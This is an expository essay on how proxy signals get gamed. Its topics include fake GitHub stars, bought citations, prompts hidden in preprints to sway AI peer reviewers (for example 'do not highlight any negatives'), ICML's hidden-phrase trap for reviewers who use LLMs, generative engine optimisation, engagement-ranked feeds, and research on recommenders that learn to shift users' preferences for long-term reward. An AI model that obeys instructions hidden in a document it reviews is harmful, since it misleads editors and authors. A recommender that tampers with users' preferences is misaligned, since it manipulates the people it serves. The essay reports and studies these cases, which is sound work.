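*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars, given between July 2019 and December 2024, for two patterns that sellers of fake stars find hard to avoid. One was an account that starred one project and did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within 30 days of each other. The search found 6.0 million suspected fakes. Some had gone to popular projects that probably never bought any, because fake accounts also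 star well-known software to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only projects where suspected fakes made up more than a tenth of all stars and where, in at least one month, there were over 50 suspected fakes and they made up more than half of that month's stars. This left 18,617 projects.

The researchers tested their tool on a known malware campaign, because buying stars to test it would have paid the sellers. The tool detected 81 per cent of the campaign's projects and 76 per cent of its accounts. By January 2025, about 90 per cent of all the projects it had flagged were gone from GitHub, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. A deletion does not prove that a project bought stars, since GitHub also removes projects for containing malware, but a difference this large makes it unlikely that most of the flagged projects were ordinary ones.

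Fake stars surged in 2024. He and colleagues flagged 16.66 per cent of the projects that received at least 50 stars in July, the peak month. But few of these campaigns seem to have reached a wide audience. Only 78 of the 18,617 flagged projects appeared in an archive of GitHub's list of trending projects, although the archive covered just five programming languages. About 70 per cent of the software packages linked to flagged projects had no other packages in their registry depending on them.

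The researchers also followed projects month by month to see whether fake stars attracted real ones. A 1 per cent increase in fake stars was associated with about 0.07 per cent more real stars the next month, 0.03 per cent more the month after, and about 0.04 per cent fewer after that. The same increase in real stars was associated with 0.36 per cent more real stars the next month. These are correlations, and an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and lose users for unrelated reasons. Still, they give a software company little reason to buy fake stars. Later losses matter less to a criminal. Most of the deleted projects had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were probably malware in disguise. About 84 per cent of all flagged projects were active for less than ten days.

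He and colleagues recommend that GitHub give more weight to stars from established users, or highlight how many people use a project. In the strategic classification model, both changes make it harder to fake a higher score. The suspect accounts rarely reported bugs, proposed changes or joined discussions, which suggests that these activities are harder to fake in bulk than stars.

Academic citations are valuable because universities and funders use them to judge researchers. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) documents their sale. Researchers had already studied authors who cite their own work heavily and groups who agree to cite each other, both of which leave traces in the network of citations. A bought citation may leave no trace there, because the payment happens outside the network, so analysing who cites whom can't prove that somebody paid. Google Scholar makes the trade easier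 by indexing almost any document it finds online, which the paper demonstrated with a profile for a fictional academic. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) calls the practice "blatant and effective" on that social network for researchers. Authorship is also sold openly. *BuyTheBy* (2026) gathers 18,710 advertisements from paper mills, businesses that sell places as authors on research papers, together with 51,812 dated prices.

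### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Peer reviewers decide which papers a journal or conference accepts, and many now use AI to help write their reports. An author can exploit this because a language model receives the paper and the reviewer's request as one stream of text, and may follow instructions in the paper. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden messages to AI reviewers in 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Some of the messages included the instruction "do not highlight any negatives", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to the Nikkei Asia article, which is reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *'Positive review only'* (2025).

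Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for the known phrases and found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv and none on four other preprint servers. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, two contained both, and three contained a whole outline of praise with only trivial criticisms. Eighteen is a minimum, because an author could hide a message in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper. The wording was often identical across papers, which suggests to Lin that authors were copying one another more than devising their own deceptions.

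Some authors who hid prompts in their papers said they were only trying to catch reviewers who broke a ban on AI. Lin finds this hard to believe, since someone setting a real trap would request something neutral or absurd, and all of these prompts were requests for praise. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a similar view on its *Publication Ethics* page. It considers a hidden request for a favourable review misconduct even where reviewers are not allowed to use AI, just as it is wrong to offer a bribe to someone who is not allowed to accept it. ICML found a "handful" of cases among the papers accepted for 2025. It reported the authors to its oversight board but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away.

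How well hidden messages work depends on the model and on what the reviewer asks for. Lin cites an experiment in which such manipulation raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but hidden messages made no difference when Lin asked a model specifically for critical comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, reports that some of the tested systems resist such messages well.

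Screening for hidden text would also not stop authors from raising an AI reviewer's scores by rewording their papers. A survey by Wang and colleagues describes an experiment in which Yang and colleagues repeatedly rewrote papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments, leaving the methods, data and results unchanged. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. Some of the increase may have been deserved because the papers were clearer, but criticisms of limitations that the rewriting had not addressed sometimes became weaker or disappeared. Another experiment in the survey suggests why. Dycke and Gurevych made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers, some with edits that broke the scientific argument and others with edits that did not affect it. The AI reviewers they tested gave the two groups scores that did not differ significantly. If a score barely depends on whether the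 argument is sound, an author gains more from polishing the text than from fixing the science. However, the survey found only limited evidence that such manipulation has changed decisions at real conferences.

### Conference organisers set traps

Reviewers can exploit the system as well. A conference counts a completed report as evidence that an expert has read the paper, but a reviewer can produce one by pasting the paper into a chatbot. For its 2026 conference, ICML used the authors' trick of hiding instructions in papers against such reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers inserted hidden text in every submission telling any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten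 billion.

ICML enforced this only against reviewers who had agreed to use no AI. It caught 506 of them, who had written 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total. People checked every flagged review by hand, and the organisers put the probability of one or more false accusations at 0.0001. The organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers, about 2 per cent of all submissions. In the strategic classification model, a penalty like this makes faking less worthwhile without holding honest reviewers to a higher standard.

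The method misses anyone who removes the instruction or rewrites the chatbot's text, and Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless cases. It therefore shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Many reviewers were caught even though news of the trap circulated for almost the entire review period.

Traps of this kind can also hurt honest authors, because reviewers may take a hidden instruction as a sign of misconduct. In 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, added hidden instructions to papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed one while reviewing a paper, assumed that its authors had planted it, and at first rejected the paper. Auer withdrew the objection after finding the same instruction in a second paper. The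 organisers told reviewers who asked about the instructions not to penalise the authors, but Auer suspects that other papers may have suffered.

### Writing to be cited by AI search

AI search tools answer a question directly and cite a few web pages, so readers have less reason to visit the sites that supplied the information. For a site owner, a citation may be the only chance of a visit. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes the trade that has grown up in response, *generative engine optimisation*, which changes web pages to make them more visible in AI-generated answers. Some of this work helps everyone, such as repairing a page that software cannot read properly. The work becomes exploitation when it wins citations for a page without making it a better source.

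*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites experiments in which text inserted into web pages moved products up the rankings of conversational search engines and the recommendations of language models. As with the hidden messages to reviewers, the model reads material written by someone with a stake in its answer. But the study also reports that in a recent benchmark, most methods of this kind were useless or even harmful to the pages that used them, while ordinary search engine optimisation still worked. Sellers of the new service may therefore be promising more than they can deliver.

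Citations are also an uncertain measure of success for site owners seeking them. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) analyses 21,143 valid citations from 602 test questions put to ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Perplexity. It distinguishes between a tool choosing a page as a source and that page contributing facts, wording or structure to the answer, and it finds a sharp difference between the two. A company that tracks only how often AI tools cite it may be paying for mentions that have little influence on what readers learn.

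*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) finds that Google Search covers only part of what ChatGPT cites, and that ChatGPT may not cite a page even when it appears among the search results. The study did not test any optimisation methods, but it advises site owners to recheck theirs whenever the model or the system around it changes. Frequent changes mean that any trick works for less time, though they also inconvenience honest publishers.

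Audits listed in *What Drives AI Citations?* found that AI search tools strongly favour third-party pages about a company over the company's own. This makes the signal harder to fake, because the company has to persuade or pay somebody else. PageRank had the same advantage but lost much of it once people began making and selling links to raise rankings.

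## Recommenders that rank by engagement

A social media feed ranks posts by the behaviour of ordinary readers, most of whom have no stake in where a post appears. Forgery is therefore less of a problem for feeds than for links, stars or citations. But even genuine behaviour can be a poor guide to what readers value, and people who write posts can learn which behaviour raises a post's rank.

### From candidate posts to a feed

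When someone opens a feed, the platform gathers candidate posts, usually recent ones from accounts the person follows and some from elsewhere. For each candidate, a trained model estimates the probability that this person will take each of several actions, such as liking the post, sharing it or replying. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

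score(post, user) = Σ *w*(action) × P(user takes that action on the post)

The probabilities come from records of past behaviour, but the company chooses the weights.

Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023, but not the trained models or the data behind them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes it as a standard engagement-prediction system. Readings of the weights differ. *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, so a reply is worth 27 likes. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* cites a reading in which a reply is worth 27 retweets and a retweet is worth two likes, so a reply is worth 54 likes. On either reading, a post that draws replies by starting an argument can easily outrank one that people enjoy without replying.

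The table shows how this happens for one user and two invented posts. One is a neighbour's guide to protecting a house from floods, and the other is an insulting post about supporters of a political party. The three weights are among those Facebook adopted in 2018.

| | Weight | Flood guide | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 5 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
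| Chance of a substantial comment | 30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **Score** | | **0.80** | **1.85** |
| User's own rating, out of 10 | | 8 | 3 |

The insult ranks first in the feed with more than twice the guide's score, although the user is six times as likely to like the guide. Comments account for 1.50 of the insult's 1.85 points, and the comment might well be an objection. With the other weights unchanged, the insult ranks first whenever a comment counts for more than 3.75 likes. More accurate predictions would not help, because every probability in the table could be exactly right and the formula would still leave out the user's rating.

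### Watch time at YouTube

In 2012, YouTube tried to base its recommendations on a better signal by giving watch time more weight than clicks. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the earlier reliance on clicks to recommending a television programme because many people had landed on it while changing channels. YouTube later made a similar change to its search results.

In a second post that year, YouTube explained that it was trying to lengthen the whole visit, not just the time spent on one video. A video watched for four minutes that leads to twelve more minutes of other videos would therefore contribute more than one watched for ten minutes before the viewer leaves. Some creators had already shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might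 backfire.

Counting the whole visit made the signal harder for creators to manipulate, because they control only their own videos. It also brought the signal closer to the company's commercial interest. A viewer who finds a good answer in two minutes and leaves contributes less to the signal than one who keeps searching for an hour.

YouTube argued that people who watched more were happier with what they had found, and noted that longer viewing would also bring its partners more revenue. It cited an immediate rise in watch time as evidence that the change was working. But any competent optimiser raises the quantity it targets, so the rise could not show that viewers were happier. YouTube conceded this in a later account of its recommendations, whose author remembers staying up late watching random videos when a language lesson or a cooking tutorial would have been a better use of the time.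 The company's satisfaction surveys were meant to address this problem.

### Facebook's points for interaction

Facebook changed its ranking signal in January 2018. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations between friends and show less from publishers and businesses. He also promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more out of it.

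Falling engagement also gave the company a less public motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal documents of the kind that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. It shows that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave. Facebook responded with a measure called *meaningful social interactions*.

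Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that a team worked out the weights in little more than a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments to estimate how much more people would post as a result. These experiments measured what keeps people posting, which may differ from what their readers value. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys seemed limited because they apparently did not ask about the content of posts or comments.

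The resulting scale gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. Metz reports 15 points for accepting an invitation to an event, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people involved only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A significant comment from a stranger therefore earned 9 points, nine times the base value of a like. A comment could qualify as significant by containing about five different words, so an insult could easily qualify.

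The change did much of what Facebook wanted. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but an internal note from 2019 quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had become worse.

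Publishers noticed which posts the new signal rewarded. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was spreading while articles about animals and self-care struggled. One BuzzFeed post, about things that white people are "guilty of saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, as BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments. The pattern also held in a check of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

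Political parties also adapted to the change. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more negative has a reason to blame the platform, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. A company spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and another pointed out that the ranking had counted likes, comments and shares before 2018.

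Even for Facebook's own purposes, the signal worked better in some countries than in others, and it soon became less effective. In April 2018 the company found that the signal was reducing the number of daily Android app users in India. By September Facebook was giving more weight to video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 its ranking team concluded that optimising for the signal was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

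Facebook staff proposed several corrections, including one to a component that promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share it or comment on it. Early tests showed that weakening this component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her notes of a meeting with Zuckerberg, the company would not launch the extension if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the measure it was meant to correct.

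Changing a single weight may achieve little, as Facebook's angry reaction shows. Each angry reaction at first counted for 5 points, like every other emoji reaction. Facebook later cut this to 1.5, and in September 2020 told staff that it would fall to zero around 1 October. The same update was meant to stop counting deleted and single-character comments. According to a planning document from July, the team had asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

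If every emoji reaction to the insult in the table is angry, setting the weight of angry reactions to zero lowers the insult's score from 1.85 to 1.55, which is still nearly twice the flood guide's score. Most of the insult's score comes from comments, and the formula gives them the same weight whether they are furious or friendly.

### What engagement ranking selects

Facebook's documents cannot fully separate the effect of ranking from users' own choices, because somebody who follows angry accounts will see angry posts in any order. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and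 the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shuffled together.

The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means that the engagement feed scored higher.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
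| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the engagement feed, 62 per cent of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. But the last two rows, which are the most relevant to the proxy signal, show that participants wanted its tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

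The audit captured only one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a large national survey. It probably also understates the influence of ranking in one respect, because the chronological feed already contains some of the algorithm's effects. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors learn to write what it rewards.

Brady and colleagues ran a longer experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, and published the study in *Nature* in 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans each received one of three feeds at random for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another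 showed the newest posts first. The third reduced the influence of very frequent posters, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

The engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Users of the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, which surprised the researchers. However, their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

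The third feed showed fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement feed, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. A platform could cut down on such posts without making its users less happy, at least on a network with a mostly left-leaning membership. Building the feeds gave the researchers a control that Milli and colleagues lacked, but the engagement feed only imitated those on X and Facebook. Both studies found that ranking by engagement selects angrier and more hostile posts.

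### From what people see to what they think

A feed can change what people read without changing their opinions. Researchers often study this by measuring *affective polarisation*, the difference between how people feel about their own party and about the other one. They ask people to rate each party from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer" and compare the ratings.

Researchers working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. They gave some users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts from others' feeds, and showed a third group fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or a range of other political attitudes. The experiments did change participants' behaviour, though. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, note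 that removing reshares led people to spend less time on Facebook and click on partisan news less often.

These results are strong evidence that an engagement feed does not quickly make its individual users much more hostile, but weaker evidence about the platform as a whole. The Polish party that turned to negative posts wrote them for everyone, so those posts would have appeared in a chronological feed too. Reordering posts for a small group of users gives a party no reason to write differently.

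Germano and colleagues model a platform that ranks news items by their number of clicks plus η times their number of "highlights", such as likes and shares. People with extreme views are more likely to highlight items, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top. Suppose a moderate article has 100 clicks and 5 shares, while an extreme one has 60 clicks and 20 shares. With η at 1, the moderate article leads by 105 to 80. With η at 5, the extreme one leads by 160 to 125, and its higher position then brings it more clicks. In the model, raising η increases both engagement and polarisation, and lowers the accuracy of the news people read. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing platforms on each highlight to make a high η less profitable.

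They also looked for this effect in survey data from Italy and the United States. After Facebook's 2018 change, people who relied on the internet for political news, and especially on Facebook, moved further towards the extremes than people who did not, and their affective polarisation also rose. The change in extremism may have taken time to appear, which could help explain why three-month experiments missed it. The surveys cover the whole platform, which the Meta experiments could not do, but they are weaker evidence of causation because people were not randomly assigned to get their news online. The two groups may have diverged for other reasons.

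More recent experiments have found that some rankings can change attitudes a little. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Their 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that either left their feeds unchanged or applied one of the five rankings.

| Ranking | What it did | Significant effect on polarisation index (standard deviations) |
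|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | none |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, outrage and similar posts | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | none |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted would appeal to both parties | none |
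| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Several of these rankings use *bridging*, which favours material that can appeal to both sides of a divide. Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, is also based on bridging. All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but the experiment was too small to show that any ranking was better than another. Taken together, the five rankings reduced the polarisation index by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between the two parties on the feeling thermometer narrowed by 1.5 points, about as much as it has typically widened in two and a half years. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

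The effect is small and needs some caution, especially because polarisation was one of ten main outcomes and only just over a fifth of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the final survey. However, those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed. The effect is also similar to the 2.1 points that another team, Piccardi and colleagues, achieved in ten days by moving hostile political posts down people's X feeds. The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform that adopted these rankings might see a larger effect.

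The organisers think they succeeded where the Meta studies did not because they tested different changes. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* points out that the Meta studies tried chronological feeds, fewer reshares and more content from the other side, but did not favour posts from the other side that might bring people together. This explanation is plausible and fits the null result of a 2026 study that switched X users between chronological and algorithmic feeds. Sorting by time removes the engagement signal but adds nothing designed to improve how people see their opponents.

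The commercial effect was small. Active use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X. X's ranking was therefore not already maximising the time people spent there, since an outside team could increase it. X, at least, seems to be missing an opportunity to improve both its feed and its business. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which suggests that a feed can reduce hostility and still be less pleasant to read.

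### Does behaviour reveal what people want?

Defenders of engagement ranking say that what people do (*revealed preference*, in economics) is better evidence of their preferences than what they say (*stated preference*). A survey answer commits people to almost nothing, so they can claim to want serious journalism and then spend the evening watching arguments. Surveys also cover only a tiny share of posts, whereas every visit to a feed produces behaviour the recommender can learn from.

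A Facebook employee made a version of this case in a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", which Gizmodo published with other documents from Haugen's collection. The employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", because people used Facebook less as soon as the company switched ranking off. But the employee also thought that ranking had made friendships on the site worse. Once an algorithm hides the posts of people you barely know, adding them as friends has no downside, and in the employee's view "friend" comes to mean someone who might one day post something interesting.

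The fall in use is good evidence that people prefer some ranking to none. It does not show that they prefer ranking by engagement to every other kind, because Facebook's test compared it only with a list of the newest posts, which is easy to improve on. A feed sorted by predicted satisfaction might keep people just as well, and the result on X gives some reason to think that other rankings can do better even on time spent.

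Applying revealed preference also requires choosing which behaviour to treat as evidence of what people prefer. When YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, views fell while viewing time rose, though both measured what the same people did. Facebook, not its users, decided that a comment was worth 30 likes, partly because of the effect on how much people would post. A formula can also count behaviour as approval when it means the opposite, as when thousands of people commented on a BuzzFeed post to say that it should not exist.

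Participants in the Twitter audit's survey may have been embarrassed to admit that they enjoyed angry political tweets, which would make the engagement feed look worse than it was. Embarrassment is unlikely to explain everything, however. Participants saw tweets from the two feeds in random order, so they could not simply mark down whatever an algorithm had chosen, and they rated the engagement feed slightly higher overall. But embarrassment would be strongest for political tweets, and a survey alone cannot rule it out.

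Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce participants' embarrassment by asking them to arrange a feed for an imaginary person. The participants, all aged 18 to 24, had said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The feeds they arranged were of higher quality than one built to maximise engagement, and the participants found their own feeds more satisfying. They chose posts for entertainment and personal relevance as well as quality. The study helps explain the gap between stated preferences and behaviour, but it cannot show how common the gap is, because it had only 20 participants and deliberately left out people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences.

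Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference made feeds calmer but also more one-sided. They built a third feed from the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that the participant had rated. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, but almost all of this reduction came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

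This result may depend on the small pool of tweets. Half had come from the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The kind of group also matters. In an earlier study of Facebook, Agan and colleagues defined groups by race or religion and found the reverse. Engagement ranking favoured people's own group, and stated preferences reduced that bias. People may endorse their political loyalty on reflection but favour their own race more by reflex.

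Behaviour and survey answers are both proxy signals. Behavioural data is plentiful but mixes interest with irritation and habit. Survey answers are closer to what users want for themselves, but they are scarce, and a feed that gives each user what they want may still be bad for political life. Some researchers combine the two by using engagement only to the extent that it predicts what people say they value. YouTube's predicted ratings serve a similar purpose.

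### The addictive-design cases

American courts have begun to consider whether heavy use of a platform reflects addiction. In March 2026 a verdict in Los Angeles held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, responsible for damage to a young woman's mental health and awarded $6 million. She says her addiction to their platforms began in childhood. A judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, so the companies would have to appeal to a higher court. US states have also sued over the design of social media.

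If the woman's account is right, the hours she spent on these platforms were a symptom of harm, but a system that counts watch time or visits would have recorded them as success. The verdict concerns only one person's injury and the companies' responsibility for it. It cannot show how much of the harm came from ranking by engagement rather than from other features, such as notifications or autoplay. It also cannot show whether she would have fared better with a different feed, which a randomised experiment would test.

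## Recommenders that change what users want

A recommender can get more clicks by finding items that suit its users better, or by changing the users until they prefer the items it already has.

Suppose a recommender shows a user one video a day from either of two series. The user clicks on series A with probability 0.5, however often it appears. For series B the probability is 0.3 for the first three showings and 0.8 after that, because by then the user has acquired a taste for it. Over *n* showings, where *n* is at least three, the expected numbers of clicks are:

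A: 0.5*n*

B: 3 × 0.3 + 0.8(*n* − 3) = 0.8*n* − 1.5

The two series tie at five showings, and B is ahead from the sixth. Over 30 showings, B gets 22.5 clicks and A gets 15. A recommender that maximises the chance of the next click will always choose A, and may never collect data on how the user would respond to a fourth showing of B. One that maximises the month's clicks will choose B despite three poor days. Counting later clicks for less makes little difference. If each day's click counts γ times as much as the previous day's and the showings never end, B has the higher total when 0.3 + 0.5γ³ is above 0.5, or when γ is above about 0.74. Designers of reinforcement learning systems usually choose higher values.

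### Models that change their own data

The framework behind Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering comes from an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). It defines two standards for a model that affects its own data. A model is *stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is *optimal* if no other model would have a lower error once in use, when each is judged on the data that its own use produces.

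Their biased-coin example works equally well for a recommender. Suppose half of a site's users are sports fans (*x* = 1) and half are not (*x* = −1). For a sports video, the model predicts a click with probability 0.5 + θ*x*, and the true probability is 0.5 + (0.1 + 0.3θ)*x*. The larger θ is, the more differently the model treats the two groups, and the more their behaviour diverges as a result.

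| Model | θ | Predicted clicks by fans | Actual clicks by fans | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.10 | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.14 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though its forecasts are wrong. Its exaggerated forecasts push the two groups further apart, and people with more extreme habits are easier to predict.

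In this example, retraining instead takes θ from 0.10 to 0.13, then to 0.139, and on towards the stable value of 0.143. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model when the error function is suitably curved and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of methods that update continuously, and mentions recommenders as a natural case.

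Routine retraining therefore behaves like the one-step recommender that always shows series A, because it fits users as they are and does not look for ways to change them. But it still influences them. The stable model in the table raises fans' clicks to 64.3 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when there is no influence. A stable model is not necessarily accurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error.

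### How training can restore an incentive

If looking ahead causes the problem, an obvious safeguard is to reward a recommender only for the next click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether this is enough. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that a system causes in its own input data. They are concerned that an incentive to cause such changes can exist in the environment but stay hidden from the learner until someone changes the training method.

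In one of their tests an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its own previous choice.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. Cooperating is like showing series B, because it gives up reward now to improve the situation later. An agent rewarded only for the current step should always defect, which is what the designers want in this test, and ordinary one-step learners did.

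Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Learners that had been cooperating tended to be earning higher rewards when compared, so the procedure copied them. In large populations the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each one's reward still covered only a single step. More frequent comparisons made cooperation more common.

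The incentive could return even without a population. Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore all future reward. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its reward estimate for cooperation can then be about as high as its estimate for defection.

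Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which users become more interested in any topic they see, and return more often if they like what they get. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. The simulation shows that the training method can increase the change in users' interests while the stated objective stays the same. It cannot show how easily real readers change, because the researchers built the shifts into it.

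Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of its earlier influence goes to another learner. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site. A company that trains its recommenders on the next click can still select for long-term influence, much as population-based training did, if it runs several versions for months and keeps whichever gets the most engagement.

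### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that do plan ahead. *User tampering* is their term for a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions or preferences to increase its long-term reward. They locate the possibility with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One path is harmless:

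recommendation → clicks → reward

Another passes through the user's mind:

recommendation → opinions → later clicks → reward

The second path makes it possible for a recommender to learn to tamper, but it may never do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender *exploits* tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

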